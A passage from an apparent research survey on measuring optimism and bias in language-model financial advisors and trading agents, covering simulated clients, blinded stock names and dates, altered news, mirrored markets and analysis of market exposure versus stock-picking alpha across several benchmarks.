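None of these methods makes up for a lack of data. If yearly returns have a standard deviation of 18 points, an auditor needs about 50 years of forecasts before a level error of five points can be clearly distinguished from luck. For forecasts of the whole market, it is therefore more practical to compare the advisor's figure with an estimate of what the evidence warranted than to wait for results. Researchers have made this comparison using past returns and artificial series.

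### Simulated clients in a real market

A trading record also can't show how advice affects a client, because nobody knows what the client would have done without it. *SHIJIANBENCH* (Gong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by replaying the real prices of about 2,000 Chinese mutual funds from February 2021 to January 2026 to 27 simulated investors. The investors differed in their appetite for risk, financial knowledge and wealth. Language models played each investor's competing motives, such as fear of losses and hope of gains, and then settled on a daily decision. An unsure investor could consult the advisor.

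The researchers ran each investor through the same market with and without an advisor, so the difference between the two runs measures the effect of the advice rather than the state of the market.

An advisor's total score runs from 0 to 100. It is based 70% on the investors' gains and losses compared with the run without an advisor, 20% on the advisor's value to the investment platform, for instance through keeping customers, and 10% on the quality of the advice as rated by GPT-4o. The table includes two simple advisors for comparison. The neutral one only reports facts about the market and the account, and the other applies fixed rules to the client's situation.

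| Advisor | Bear | Sideways | Bull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral information | 52.8 | 49.7 | 40.5 |
| Fixed personal rules | 61.0 | 51.5 | 45.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 62.1 | 57.5 | 47.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.7 | 57.2 | 47.3 |
| GPT-5 | 60.8 | 56.2 | 46.4 |
| Fin-R1 | 56.9 | 42.7 | 33.1 |
| FinGPT-MT | 56.4 | 39.6 | 30.1 |

Every advisor scored lowest in the bull market. The drop must come largely from the market and the scoring method, because the score of the neutral advisor, which recommends nothing, fell almost as much as DeepSeek's. An auditor who saw only DeepSeek's row might instead attribute the drop to poor advice.

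Subtracting the neutral advisor's score in each type of market gives a fairer comparison. DeepSeek's lead varied little, at 9.3 points in the bear market, 7.7 in the sideways market and 7.1 in the bull market. Two smaller models specialized in finance lost their lead when the market rose. Fin-R1 was 4.2 points ahead of the neutral advisor in the bear market but 7.4 behind in the bull market, and FinGPT-MT went from 3.6 ahead to 10.5 behind. Consistently cautious advice would produce this pattern, since caution helps in a falling market and costs money in a rising one, but the total score combines too many things to confirm that explanation.

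The mixed score also overstates how well the leading models did for investors. Over the whole period, DeepSeek's total was 1.9 points higher than the fixed rules' total because of GPT-4o's ratings of its answers. The rules did slightly better on the investors' gains and losses (64.9 against 64.1).

Gong and colleagues fixed the dates of the three regimes with experts before evaluating any advisor, so they could not choose dates to favor a particular one. But the experts already knew how prices had moved. The bull market starts on September 24, 2024, and an advisor talking to a client that week could not have known that it would last. Because the regimes are defined by how prices turned out, scoring within the bull market favors an advisor that always urges clients to buy.

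The benchmark's existing labels would allow a better division. Each conversation has a label for that day's market, such as "down", which GPT-4o uses to check that the advisor hasn't described a falling market as a rally. Sorting the conversations by the previous day's label would divide them into market regimes that the advisor could have known about.

One of the benchmark's rules gives a total score of zero to any advisor that even once guarantees a profit or tells a client that losses will definitely recover. All the advisors passed, so GPT-4o found no such promises in any of their conversations. This is good evidence against blatant optimism, but an advisor could overstate a fund's prospects by several points without breaking the rule.

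The results apply to real clients only as far as the simulated investors behave like them. Gong and colleagues adjusted the simulated investors to resemble 7,199 real users of an investment platform. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the match was 0.79 for selling after sharp market falls and 0.72 for buying after sharp rises, so it was weaker in booming markets. The newer advisors' training data also probably covered much of this period, so their advice may have drawn on information about how some of these markets turned out.

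## Markets with names hidden or events changed

An auditor who relies on real markets must either wait for a crash or use a past one, whose outcome may already be in the language model's training data. The auditor can avoid both problems with a counterfactual environment, a test case that differs from the original only in conditions the auditor chooses.

An auditor can hide a company's name but keep its price record to see how much of the advisor's assessment comes from the name. Turning good news into bad while keeping the name shows how strongly the advisor reacts to conditions. A simulated market can also supply the outcomes of decisions nobody made, which historical records lack. Researchers have mostly used these methods to study memory and decision-making, so an auditor has to adapt them to study optimism.

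### Four levels of blinding

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, used blinding, hiding names and dates so that models could not use what they remembered about them. In their benchmark, KTD-FIN, language models trade the stocks in the CSI300, an index of 300 large Chinese companies. The models see only prices, trading volumes and figures calculated from them. So a model that cites a company's brand or industry to justify a purchase must have learned about the company in training.

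| Level | Company | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Real stock code | Real date |
| Stock-blind | Alias, such as "asset_0006" | Real date |
| Date-blind | Real stock code | Day number |
| Blinded | Alias | Day number |

The returns and volatilities come from the original prices at every level, so only the labels differ. When a blinded model looks up a stock, the software translates the alias into the real code and then translates the answer back, so the model never sees the real code.

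The two middle levels separate a model's memory of companies from its memory of periods. An auditor studying optimism needs both levels, because a model that recognizes the first weeks of a famous rally can be optimistic based on later prices that nobody had seen at the time.

Zhu and colleagues tested all four levels on one model, Step-3.5-Flash, made by the Chinese company StepFun, where several of them work. With real codes and dates, it recommended Kweichow Moutai as a "liquor leader". With both hidden, it wrote only about ranks, returns and volatility. With only the companies hidden, it wrote that one stock's "fundamental support remains strong", although it had no information about the company's business. Memory of the company can't explain that claim, so blinding doesn't stop a model from giving unfounded reasons to buy.

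In the paper's preliminary check, a model that could see real stock codes described SH601857 (PetroChina) as a "defensive blue-chip" with strong protection against losses, and increased its position. With the codes hidden, it declined to trade in all 25 cases.

The refusals seem to come from the benchmark's memory-only mode, in which a model gets a list of stocks and its own account but no prices. Zhu and colleagues instead write that the model received the same numbers both times, which would mean that the name alone made the difference. The instructions for the memory-only mode allow a model to place no orders if it has no basis for a decision, and a blinded model has none. Step-3.5-Flash had a median return of −0.16% in this mode with real names and exactly 0.00% when blinded, because it then kept all its money in cash. When given prices, it readily bought anonymous stocks.

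If the 25 refusals do come from the memory-only mode, they were the right response to having no evidence and don't show that the model is cautious. The trades with real names are more informative, because the names alone were enough to prompt a bet on rising prices. Models in KTD-FIN start with cash and can't bet on falling prices, so every first purchase is such a bet. This doesn't show that the model was too optimistic, since it may have known good things about these companies, and a loss of 0.16% over about two months is too small to prove it wrong.

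Three other models, GPT-5.5, Doubao Seed 2.0 and Claude Opus 4.7, placed orders on more days when names and dates were hidden. All three could look up prices. Claude's share of days without orders fell from 20% to 2%, and its trading volume more than tripled. Each model's median return fell by between 1.0 and 1.3 percentage points. The models may have lost the benefit of remembering which stocks did well, or they may have lost useful knowledge about the companies. Extra trading costs probably contributed to Claude's lower return.

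### How well the names stayed hidden

Price records can reveal a company's identity even without its name. To test this, Zhu and colleagues showed the blinded data to ten models and asked them to identify 200 combinations of stock and date.

| What the model had to find | Best of ten models | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Company, first guess | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| Company, five guesses | 10.2% | 1.4% |
| Date within seven trading days | 16.0% | 1.9% |
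| Company in five guesses and date within seven trading days | 1.5% | 0.0% |

The paper concludes from the low rate in the last row that the blinding works. That is reasonable for the companies, which even the best models rarely identified, but less convincing for the dates. GLM-5.1 guessed within seven trading days of the true date eight times as often as expected by chance, and within 90 days in 46% of cases, compared with 25% by chance.

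A model can spoil a test of optimism just by recognizing the date. If it dates a record to September 2024, it may draw on training data showing that Chinese stocks soon soared, even if it can't identify any of them. In KTD-FIN, only the last of the ten short test periods falls after Step-3.5-Flash's training cutoff. An auditor who wants to compare booms and slumps should therefore check separately whether the advisor can date the data.

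### Evidence that disappears with the name

A name can also carry legitimate evidence. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, give the example of a company that announces 10,000 layoffs. At a struggling retailer, the layoffs suggest deeper trouble, but at a highly profitable technology company they may signal good cost control. Anonymization reduces both announcements to an unnamed firm laying off an unstated number of people.

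To measure this loss, Wu and colleagues used transcripts of companies' conference calls from after GPT-4o-mini's training cutoff, so the model could not have learned the outcomes in training. The model estimated the risk of a credit-rating downgrade from the original and anonymized versions of each transcript. Estimates from the originals predicted downgrades better, and estimates from the anonymized versions added no significant information. About 59% of the loss arose because the model interpreted the same passage differently. The rest arose because anonymization removed a relevant passage or led the model to rely on a different one.

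An advisor's named and blinded assessments can differ for reasons other than bias, so the gap between them doesn't measure bias. Suppose an advisor gives a famous company a 70% chance of a good year, but gives the same figures only 60% without the name. The ten-point difference could come from memory of that year, unjustified faith in a famous name, or reasonable use of what the advisor knows about the company. The auditor can rule out memory by using only dates after the training cutoff. Choosing between the other two explanations requires results for many companies. If famous companies have good years ten percentage points more often than obscure ones with the same figures, the higher forecast was justified.

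Telling a model to ignore what it knows about later events is not a reliable substitute for blinding. *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) cites evidence that such instructions reduce the problem without eliminating it, and proposes swapping names between texts instead of deleting them. An auditor could similarly swap the names on a famous company's figures and an obscure company's figures. If the same name gets the higher assessment after the swap, the figures can't be the reason for it.

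### Altered news, prices and indicators

In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) kept the company names and changed the facts, the reverse of blinding. For each of ten well-known US stocks, including Apple, Tesla and Nvidia, they chose 30 important dates between January 2022 and June 2023 and altered what five trading systems would see on those dates. They rewrote or removed news, replaced price records with averages or random movements, and changed technical indicators and company valuations. All five systems used GPT-4o, whose training data covered the whole period.

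Their main measure is prediction consistency:

prediction consistency = predictions that stayed the same / all predictions

A system that changed its prediction in 60 of 300 cases would score 240 / 300 = 0.80. The last column of the table follows from a second measure in the paper. It shows, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much a system's confidence changed when its prediction stayed the same.

| System | Prediction consistency | Average change in confidence |
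|---|---|---|
| FinMem | 0.82 | 0.13 |
| QuantAgent | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| FinAgent | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| FinCon | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| TradingAgents | 0.69 | 0.30 |

FinMem kept 82% of its predictions after the facts changed. Li, Zeng and colleagues conclude that the systems mostly repeat memorized information. The scores suggest that the systems react weakly to the changes, but the last column shows they did not ignore them entirely. TradingAgents' confidence moved by 0.30 on average even when its prediction stayed the same.

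An unchanged prediction can also be correct. If the evidence warrants an 80% chance of a rise before the alteration and 60% after it, a system should predict a rise both times. Without an estimate of how much each alteration should matter, nobody can say whether the right score for these cases was 0.3 or 0.8.

Even real insensitivity would not be optimism, because a system scores 1 whether it always predicts a rise or always predicts a fall. Memory can also make a system pessimistic. A model that remembers that Meta's shares lost about 24% in the six weeks after September 20, 2022 would keep predicting a fall however good the altered news was. Live recommendations can be just as unresponsive. *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) reports that when Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek all rated the same stock, all three said "buy" in 97.0% of cases in calm markets and 95.6% after a fall.

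To detect optimism, an auditor has to record whether each alteration makes the news better or worse. The three examples that Li, Zeng and colleagues describe in detail all turn good news into bad. One changes Nvidia's quarterly revenue from $8.29 billion to a disappointing $7.64 billion. An auditor would also need cases that turn bad news into good. An advisor that raises its estimates fully after improvements but barely lowers them after setbacks has the same asymmetry that psychologists have looked for in people. A single consistency score for both kinds of alteration would hide that asymmetry.

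The score is also misleading when people treat lower as better. Li, Zeng and colleagues built their own trading system, which searched for strategies with low consistency, among other goals. The system scored between 0.24 and 0.34 on six assets, while one that picked "buy", "hold" or "sell" at random would score about 0.33. Their system earned good returns, so it was probably not choosing at random. But selecting for low consistency favors overreaction as much as a sensible response.

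In a related experiment, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025, *Your AI, Not Your View*) gave six models equally strong arguments for buying and selling each of 427 well-known stocks. The arguments to buy predicted a 5% gain and the arguments to sell a 5% loss. Each model chose ten times per stock, and its score was the absolute difference between the numbers of "buy" and "sell" answers, divided by ten, so the score doesn't show which choice the model favored. Llama 4 Scout's average score ranged from 0.75 to 0.96 across industries, and GPT-4.1's from 0.34 to 0.48. A model that chose at random, with equal odds, would average 0.25.

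These scores show that Llama 4 Scout had firm preferences, but ten "buy" answers and ten "sell" answers both score 1. Keeping the sign would have shown whether a model leaned towards buying. Even a consistent lean towards buying could partly reflect knowledge of the companies, because the stocks had their real names.

### A market that crashes every time

When a client follows an advisor's recommendation, nobody learns how the alternative would have turned out. *CrashGym* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem with a simulated market. In each run, a large seller appears and the price falls. In some markets, the fall then causes further falls, because the traders who normally stand ready to buy withdraw their offers or a trader with borrowed money has to sell.

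Before the crash, a language model chooses between making the indebted trader sell half its holdings early and posting a standing offer to buy. The simulator then runs the same market with each remedy and scores the results by how far and how long the price stays below its earlier level, plus the costs of the remedy. The model's regret is the better score minus the score of the remedy it chose. If early selling scores −30 and the standing offer scores −50, a model that chose the standing offer has a regret of 20.

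The main experiment used 24 new markets. In some conditions, the model could first try both remedies in a laboratory copy of the market with different random events. The researchers used each market twice, swapping the random events between the laboratory and the final test, for 48 decisions per condition. The table shows the results for Luna, a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

| What Luna could use | Average regret | Better remedy chosen |
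|---|---|---|
| A description and a run without a crash | 8.9 | 30 of 48 |
| Placebo laboratory | 6.5 | 33 of 48 |
| Full laboratory copy | 3.8 | 37 of 48 |
| Simplified laboratory copy | 2.7 | 44 of 48 |

Access to the full laboratory reduced average regret by 5.1 points, or 57%. Luna made fewer mistakes, and the average regret per mistake fell from 24 to about 17. The evidence is only suggestive. The main method gave a range of 1.0 to 9.5 points for the reduction, but an exact test gave p = 0.075, so chance remains a possible explanation.

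It is also unclear how much Luna learned from its experiments. The placebo laboratory always returned statistics from a different market, with the measured effects of the remedies set to zero, yet Luna's regret was still lower with it than with no laboratory. The difference between the placebo and the full laboratory could be due to chance. Two other versions of the model, Sol and Terra, completed fewer than half of their planned decisions, so their results can't settle this.

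The experiment tests decisions, not optimism, because every market crashes and the models never state a probability. But a similar simulator could give an auditor a known chance of a good outcome, which historical markets can't. The auditor could describe a market's rules to the advisor, ask how likely the price is to recover, and then run the market 1,000 times. If the price recovers in 400 runs, an estimate of 55% was 15 percentage points too high. The auditor would also have to include markets that boom, because otherwise an advisor that always predicts disaster would look well informed.

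### A market and its mirror image

An auditor can sometimes measure a level error without knowing the right probability. To do this, the auditor builds a market and its mirror image, in which every gain becomes an equal loss and every piece of good news becomes equally strong bad news. If the evidence justifies a *p* percent probability of a rise in the original market, the mirrored evidence justifies a 100 − *p* percent probability of a rise in the mirror image.

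As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an advisor puts the chance of a rise at 75% in the original and 45% in the mirror image. If it makes the same error *e* in both:

75 = *p* + *e*

45 = (100 − *p*) + *e*

Adding the two lines gives 120 = 100 + 2*e*, so the level error is +10 points. So *p* is 65%, and the warranted answers were 65% and 35%.

The level error stays the same even if the advisor also has a response error. If the advisor reacts one and a half times as strongly as it should, the warranted answers were 60% and 40%, and its errors were +15 and +5, which average +10. If it reacts half as strongly as it should, the warranted answers were 80% and 20%, and its errors were −5 and +25, which also average +10. The auditor can therefore calculate the average error from the mirrored pair, but needs at least one market with a known answer to measure the response.

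The test also separates insensitive advisors that prediction consistency would treat alike:

| Advisor | Original | Mirror image | Level error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 75% | 75% | 75% | +25 |
| Always says 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Always says 30% | 30% | 30% | −20 |
| Advisor in the example | 75% | 45% | +10 |

The first three never change their answers, so each has a consistency of 1. Only the first is optimistic.

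An auditor could instead leave the original market unchanged and ask for the chance of a rise, then the chance of a fall. If the answers are 75% and 45%, they again add up to 120%, but the extra 20 points now reflect over-claiming, as in OptimismBench's Skew. Optimism would raise the first answer and lower the second, so it would cancel out in the sum. The mirrored test keeps the question the same and changes the facts, so optimism raises both answers.

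A habit of saying yes would raise both answers too, because both questions ask about a rise. The auditor can separate it from optimism by asking both questions in both markets:

| | Chance of a rise | Chance of a fall |
|---|---|---|
| Original market | 75% | 29% |
| Mirror image | 45% | 59% |

The answers about a rise average 60%, ten points above the 50% that an unbiased advisor would average across the pair. The answers about a fall average 44%, six points below that 50%. As with the tournament forecasts, the optimism is half the difference between +10 and −6, or eight points, and the yes-saying is half their sum, or two points.

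### Where the mirror image breaks down

All of this depends on the warranted answers adding up to 100%, which is hard to guarantee with real price records. One way to make a mirror image is to run a price record backwards. *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (Svozil, 2026) proposes this as a stress test for trading programs, since it turns an upward trend into a downward one. The mirror image is inexact, because a rise from 100 to 125 is a gain of 25%, while the fall back to 100 is a loss of 20%.

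Reversing a price record also changes which month is the latest. If a stock gained 1%, 1% and then 5%, the reversed record starts with the large loss and ends with a small one. An advisor that follows the latest return, as GPT-4o tended to do, would get a much weaker signal from the reversed record. Flipping the sign of each return mirrors the record better because it keeps the order, giving −1%, −1% and −5%.

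Svozil adds that a transformed record is a fair test only if it still belongs to the class of markets the claim covers. The mirrored test also requires the chances of a rise in the two markets to be exact opposites. An artificial series can meet this requirement if its average return is zero and its upward and downward shocks are equally likely.

Real stock markets tend to rise over time, and a sensible forecaster expects some of that rise to continue even after a bad year. The evidence might then warrant 65% in the original market and 45% in its mirror image. A forecaster that gave these answers would seem to have a level error of +5, because they add up to 110%. The advisor that said 75% and 45% would have a true level error of +5, half of the +10 measured by the test. Psychologists' comparisons of people with the average person had a similar flaw, since unbiased answers did not average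 zero.

Stock indices also fall faster than they rise. *Fear and its implications for stock markets* examines 110 years of daily Dow Jones values, starting in 1896, and finds a clear difference between the times taken to lose and to gain 5%. *A multiscale view on inverse statistics and gain/loss asymmetry* (2008) explains that the most likely waiting time is shorter for the loss. A mirrored index would therefore rise faster than it fell, unlike any established market. An advisor that gave an odd answer might be reacting to this unusual pattern rather than to the bad news.

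Individual stocks are safer to use than indices. The two papers find no such asymmetry in individual stocks, while *Time-scale effects on the gain-loss asymmetry in stock indices* (2016) describes a weaker one. Indices probably differ because stocks move together more in falling markets. Short records also help, because the asymmetry in indices comes from movements over roughly 64 days or more. Neither choice removes the upward drift, so the auditor still has to estimate the sum of the two warranted answers.

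News and indicators are harder to mirror than prices because they have to agree with each other. One altered case in *Profit Mirage* replaces five days of rising Tesla prices with five days of falling ones, but the technical indicators improve. The relative strength index, which is low after heavy losses, rises from 28.0 to 47.8, and another measure of momentum rises from −18.26 to −0.93. An advisor that kept its prediction may have been weighing the falling price against the improving indicators, which is reasonable.

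A model may also notice that the facts are false. Li, Zeng and colleagues tested three models on 2,000 questions about market history from the same 18 months, and average accuracy ranged from 85% on prices to 93% on the effects of events. A model that remembers Nvidia's real revenue has good reason to distrust a different figure. Similarly, people in one of the updating experiments may have had reason to doubt the made-up risks.

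Invented companies avoid this problem because the model has no real history to compare them with. The cases can still look unnatural, so the auditor can show a fresh copy of the model a mix of originals and mirror images and ask which ones look altered. If it does no better than chance, the advisor's answers are unlikely to be due to suspicion that a case was altered. If it picks out the mirror images, the auditor should rewrite them before drawing any conclusion about optimism.

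## Ninety-one trading runs in a rally, a bear market and a crash

The trading benchmark rta-bench-1 combines several of these methods: different regimes, hidden names, altered news and comparisons with random choices. Wang (2026) used it in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* to test six language models on 56 large US stocks over three periods.

| Period | Trading days | Market return | Largest fall from a peak |
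|---|---|---|---|
| Rally, January to November 2026 | 217 | +12.1% | 8.9% |
| Bear market, 2022 | 251 | −18.6% | 24.5% |
| Crash and rebound, 2020 | 253 | +17.2% | 33.7% |

The main study has 91 runs, and in each run one model traded through one period. Names and dates were hidden in 48 runs and shown in the other 43. The market return is the return of SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500.

### From prompt to order

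The model made a decision after the close of every fifth trading day. Its prompt described the market, the model's account and the 56 stocks. The market description included a label such as "risk-on" or "risk-off", the recent trend, and the VIX, a measure of how much volatility option traders expect. For each stock, the prompt listed recent returns, technical indicators, up to three headlines from the past 72 hours, and a news score between −1 and 1 that a program calculated from the headlines' wording.

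The model replied with a list of orders, such as putting 10% of the account into one stock or selling half of a holding, and a short reason for each. An empty list left the account unchanged. The simulator carried out the orders at the next day's opening price and charged trading costs. The model started with $100,000, could hold up to ten stocks, and could not borrow or bet on falling prices. Uninvested money earned the interest on short-term government debt.

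The instructions didn't recommend a trading style, so a model could keep everything in cash or invest it all. The share it held in stocks is therefore a rough sign of its optimism about the market, though that share also depends on its risk tolerance.

The simulator showed a headline only if it had appeared before the close. Many earlier tests matched headlines to prices by date, so a model could read the evening's news and still trade at that afternoon's price. Wang measured the difference with a simple rule that buys a stock after good earnings news or a raised outlook and bets against it after bad news. The rule gained 0.32% per trade when headlines were matched by date and lost 0.07% when they were replayed by publication time. Matching by date can therefore make optimism based on good news look justified.

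### Exposure and alpha

A portfolio can gain because the whole market rose, because a certain style of stock did well, or because its owner chose good stocks. A regression on daily returns separates these sources:

return above cash = alpha + market exposure × market's return above cash + style effects + noise

Market exposure, or beta, is how much the portfolio moves when the market moves. The styles here are small companies, growth companies and recent winners. Alpha is the return left after accounting for all these exposures, the part that could reflect skill in choosing stocks.

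Suppose cash earns 2% a year, and an investor keeps half the money in an index fund and half in cash.

| Market's return | Portfolio's return | Gap to the market | Market exposure | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +12% | +7% | −5 points | 0.5 | 0 |
| −18% | −8% | +10 points | 0.5 | 0 |

This investor did the same thing in both years, but looks timid in the good year and wise in the bad one. If the portfolio had returned 9% in the good year with the same exposure, its alpha would have been two percentage points.

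An auditor can use market exposure to measure how much an advisor bet on stocks in general, and alpha to help judge whether its optimism about particular stocks was justified.

### Returns without stock-picking skill

The table gives each model's average return and market exposure in the runs with hidden names.

| Model | 2026 return | Exposure | 2022 return | Exposure | 2020 return | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
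| GPT-5.6 Luna | +7.8% | 0.35 | −3.7% | 0.29 | +0.9% | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +6.3% | 0.70 | −8.4% | 0.46 | +13.7% | 0.47 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +7.2% | 0.59 | −5.3% | 0.58 | +16.9% | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +8.1% | 0.59 | +0.4% | 0.55 | +25.4% | 0.34 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +2.4% | 0.23 | +1.4% | 0.01 | +7.4% | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6% | 0.19 | −1.6% | 0.25 | +10.6% | 0.19 |
| Market (SPY) | +12.1% | 1 | −18.6% | 1 | +17.2% | 1 |

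All six models did much better than the market in 2022, mostly because they held less stock. Holding less stock explains only part of Sonnet's result. With an exposure of 0.55, it should have lost roughly 10%, but it gained 0.4%. Its alpha was slightly negative (−0.5%), so its style exposures explain the difference. The models generally leaned away from growth stocks, which fell much further than the market that year.

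None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. In the median run, exposures made up 78% of the return, with gains and losses both counted as positive amounts. For example, if exposures add seven points and alpha subtracts two, exposures account for seven of the nine points, or 78%.

No single run showed a significant alpha, but this is weak evidence that the models lacked skill, because a run of about a year would need an alpha of roughly 14% to be distinguishable from luck. The average alpha over all runs is more informative. It was −2.3% a year, with a margin of error from −4.7% to +0.1%, so the models' choices probably added nothing and may have cost money.

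Wang also replaced the stock in each decision with a random one from the same sector, keeping the day and the direction of the trade, and repeated this 1,000 times. The models' decisions ranked at the 54th percentile on average, where random picks would average the 50th. Wang also says the models sold too early, because the stocks they sold went on to beat the market by 0.32% over five days. Most of that gap probably arises because the list of stocks contains today's largest companies, which by definition did well. On a rough calculation, the average stock on the list beat the market by about 0.2% every five days.

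Zhu and colleagues found much the same on Chinese stocks. They broke down the returns of ten models that traded from January 2024 to April 2026 with names and dates hidden. The CSI300 index rose 36.9% in that time and five of the models beat it, but market and style exposure explain almost all of the gains. Only Claude Opus 4.7's stock choices added to its return, contributing 0.2 points of a total of 51.8. The other nine models' choices lowered their returns by 0.7 to 77.8 points.

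The models most strongly favored stocks that had tended to rise during the trading day, whereas conventional statistical models trained on the same market tilted slightly away from them. This fits GPT-4o's tendency to follow the latest return, so some of the style gains may have come from extrapolation that happened to be profitable.

### What the holdings show about optimism

With names hidden, the models held an average of 57% of their money in stocks in 2026, 44% in 2022 and 49% in 2020. The yearly averages hide a much larger change during the 2020 crash:

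| Date in 2020 | Market | Average share in stocks |
|---|---|---|
| February 19 | Peak | 69% |
| March 23 | Low | 14% |
| End of June | Most of the loss regained | 42% |

Falling prices alone would have reduced the share from 69% to about 60%, so most of the drop came from selling. An advisor that is bullish in all conditions would have kept its holdings. In a separate test, Wang let three models borrow to hold up to twice the value of their accounts, and none of them borrowed.

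It is less clear whether the models became too pessimistic. A standard formula for how much to invest is

share in stocks = expected return above cash / (risk aversion × variance)

If an investor expects volatility to double, the variance quadruples and the share falls to a quarter of its previous level, from 69% to about 17%, even if the expected return stays the same. Volatility more than doubled in the crash, and the prompt included the VIX. The models may therefore have been avoiding risk rather than forecasting further losses.

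The models still timed their trades badly, selling most of their stock on the way down and missing much of the recovery. Nobody knew at the time that March 23 was the low, so judging them by that day alone is subject to the forecaster's dilemma. Their slowness to buy back in is better evidence of a poor response, because prices had been rising for three months by the end of June, though volatility was still well above its February level.

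Another test let the same three models bet on falling prices. During the long decline of 2022, the stocks they bet against trailed the market by 1.1% over the next five days, and being allowed to make these bets raised the models' returns by 9.0 points. In 2020, the models placed these bets after the crash, and the market rebounded quickly. The stocks they had bet against beat the market by 2.2%, and the models' returns were 14.4 points lower than without the bets. One long decline and one quick rebound are too few to show whether the models, on average, become too pessimistic after prices fall.

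An auditor could measure the response better by comparing the models' holdings on days labeled "risk-on" in the prompt with their holdings on days labeled "risk-off". Both labels are based only on information available at the time.

Similar models look far more bullish when they recommend trades than when they manage money. In Zhang's live records, nearly all of Claude's calls were buys in calm markets and 98% were buys after a fall, while DeepSeek's share of buys dropped from 82% to 68%. But those records include only "buy" and "sell" calls, so a model that switched from "buy" to "hold" out of caution would not look less bullish. A portfolio doesn't have this problem because its money has to be in either stocks or cash.

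### Why real names led to more stock

Of the 91 runs, 43 showed the real names and dates, and each of these has a matching run with both hidden. The two runs in each pair use the same model, period and seed, a number that fixes random choices such as which alias each stock gets. Showing the names and dates raised market exposure by 0.21 on average, and raised it in 38 of the 43 pairs. The averages for each period are calculated from Wang's results for the individual runs.

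| Period | Exposure, hidden | Exposure, shown | Higher when shown | Return, hidden | Return, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 14 of 15 pairs | +5.7% | +7.0% |
| 2022 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 12 of 14 pairs | −4.7% | −8.6% |
| 2020 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 12 of 14 pairs | +7.8% | +14.3% |

One possible explanation is that the models remembered what happened. Memory does improve some forecasts. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) reports that the link between a model's reading of headlines and the next day's returns is about a third stronger when a measure of the model's prior knowledge is one standard deviation higher.

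But a model that used its memory of 2022 should have held less stock that year. The models held more, by almost exactly as much as in the other two periods, and lost more money as a result. They did remember something about the year. When Wang asked Luna, without giving it any data, how individual stocks had moved in 2022, it got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. Yet when Luna had the usual data, real names did not improve its forecasts.

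If the gap came from memory of outcomes, it should also disappear after the training cutoff. Eight of the 2026 pairs fall entirely after their model's cutoff, and names raised exposure in seven of them. The average increase across all eight was 0.11, the same as for these three models in 2020 and 2022.

These eight pairs are weak evidence. Three come from Llama, which often bought one stock and kept it, and the other five average only 0.05. Luna adds more support. Its gap was 0.38 in 2026, compared with 0.35 in the earlier years, and most of the 2026 period came after its February cutoff. The first two months of the year are too short to produce a gap of that size. Luna also accounts for much of the overall result, with an average gap of 0.36 compared with 0.11 for the other models.

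Memory of outcomes is therefore unlikely to be the main cause. A favorable view of famous companies fits the data better, but models don't favor every company they can identify. In *Evaluating Company-specific Biases in Financial Sentiment Analysis using Large Language Models*, Nakagawa, Hirano and Fujimoto (2024) had seven models rate texts about Japanese companies' results from 1 (bad) to 5 (good), with and without the company's name. Adding the name raised GPT-4o's rating in 13% of cases and lowered it in 5%. It raised Claude 3 Haiku's rating in 3% of cases and lowered it in 16%. These are older models, and many of the companies were much less famous than the 56 in rta-bench-1. Lee and colleagues found that most models had firmer views of the largest US companies than of smaller ones, though those views were not necessarily favorable.

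The models may also have had less reason for caution when they knew which companies they were buying. Wu and colleagues showed that hiding names removes useful information, and a sensible investor might put less money into companies it can't identify. Luna averaged 161 trades per run with names hidden and 71 with names shown, so it seems to have held on to companies it recognized. That fits this explanation as well as it fits a favorable view of those companies.

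A model's knowledge of a company can also interfere with how it reads headlines, which *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (2023) calls a distraction effect. In the paper's tests, a trading strategy based on GPT-3.5's reading of headlines earned more when company names were removed, especially for large companies.

In rta-bench-1, showing the names did not clearly help or hurt the choice of stocks. The average alpha was −2.0% a year with names shown and −2.9% in the matching runs with names hidden, a small difference given how much alpha varies between runs. The gap in exposure also can't show which level was right, because the models may have been too hopeful with the names or too cautious without them.

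The runs also changed names and dates together. An auditor could separate their effects by hiding one at a time, as Zhu and colleagues did.

### Good news, bad news and the wrong company's news

The five models that traded regularly were more likely to buy stocks with good news. A news score one standard deviation higher raised the chance of buying a stock by 0.3 to 4.4 percentage points, compared with an overall rate of 3.0%. But the score had almost no correlation with the stock's performance against the market over the next five days (a rank correlation of 0.004). If the models bought because they expected good news to keep lifting prices, they were too optimistic about those stocks. They may still have been right about the companies, since the price can already reflect good news by the next morning.

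Wang then gave Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash news about the wrong companies. On each decision day, every stock with headlines received those of another stock, with the company names changed to match. Over 18 pairs of runs, returns were 2.2 points lower than with the correct headlines, but the uncertainty range was −5.3 to +1.1 points, so the difference could be due to chance. The average trade did slightly better, but that could also be due to chance. Removing the headlines altogether lowered returns by only 0.3 points.

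The experiment doesn't show whether cheerful news makes a model more hopeful about the market overall. Swapping headlines between companies keeps the day's mix of good and bad news the same, so a model influenced by the overall tone of the news would behave much as before. An auditor could test for this by replacing good headlines with equally strong bad ones for every stock. The direction of the effect may depend on the model, since without any headlines Luna held 13.9 points more of its money in stocks, while Gemini held 6.4 points less.

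Bad headlines hardly affected selling. The two models sold 31.4% of holdings with recent bad news when headlines were shown and 31.2% when they were hidden. The models were probably reacting to price falls, which they could see either way.

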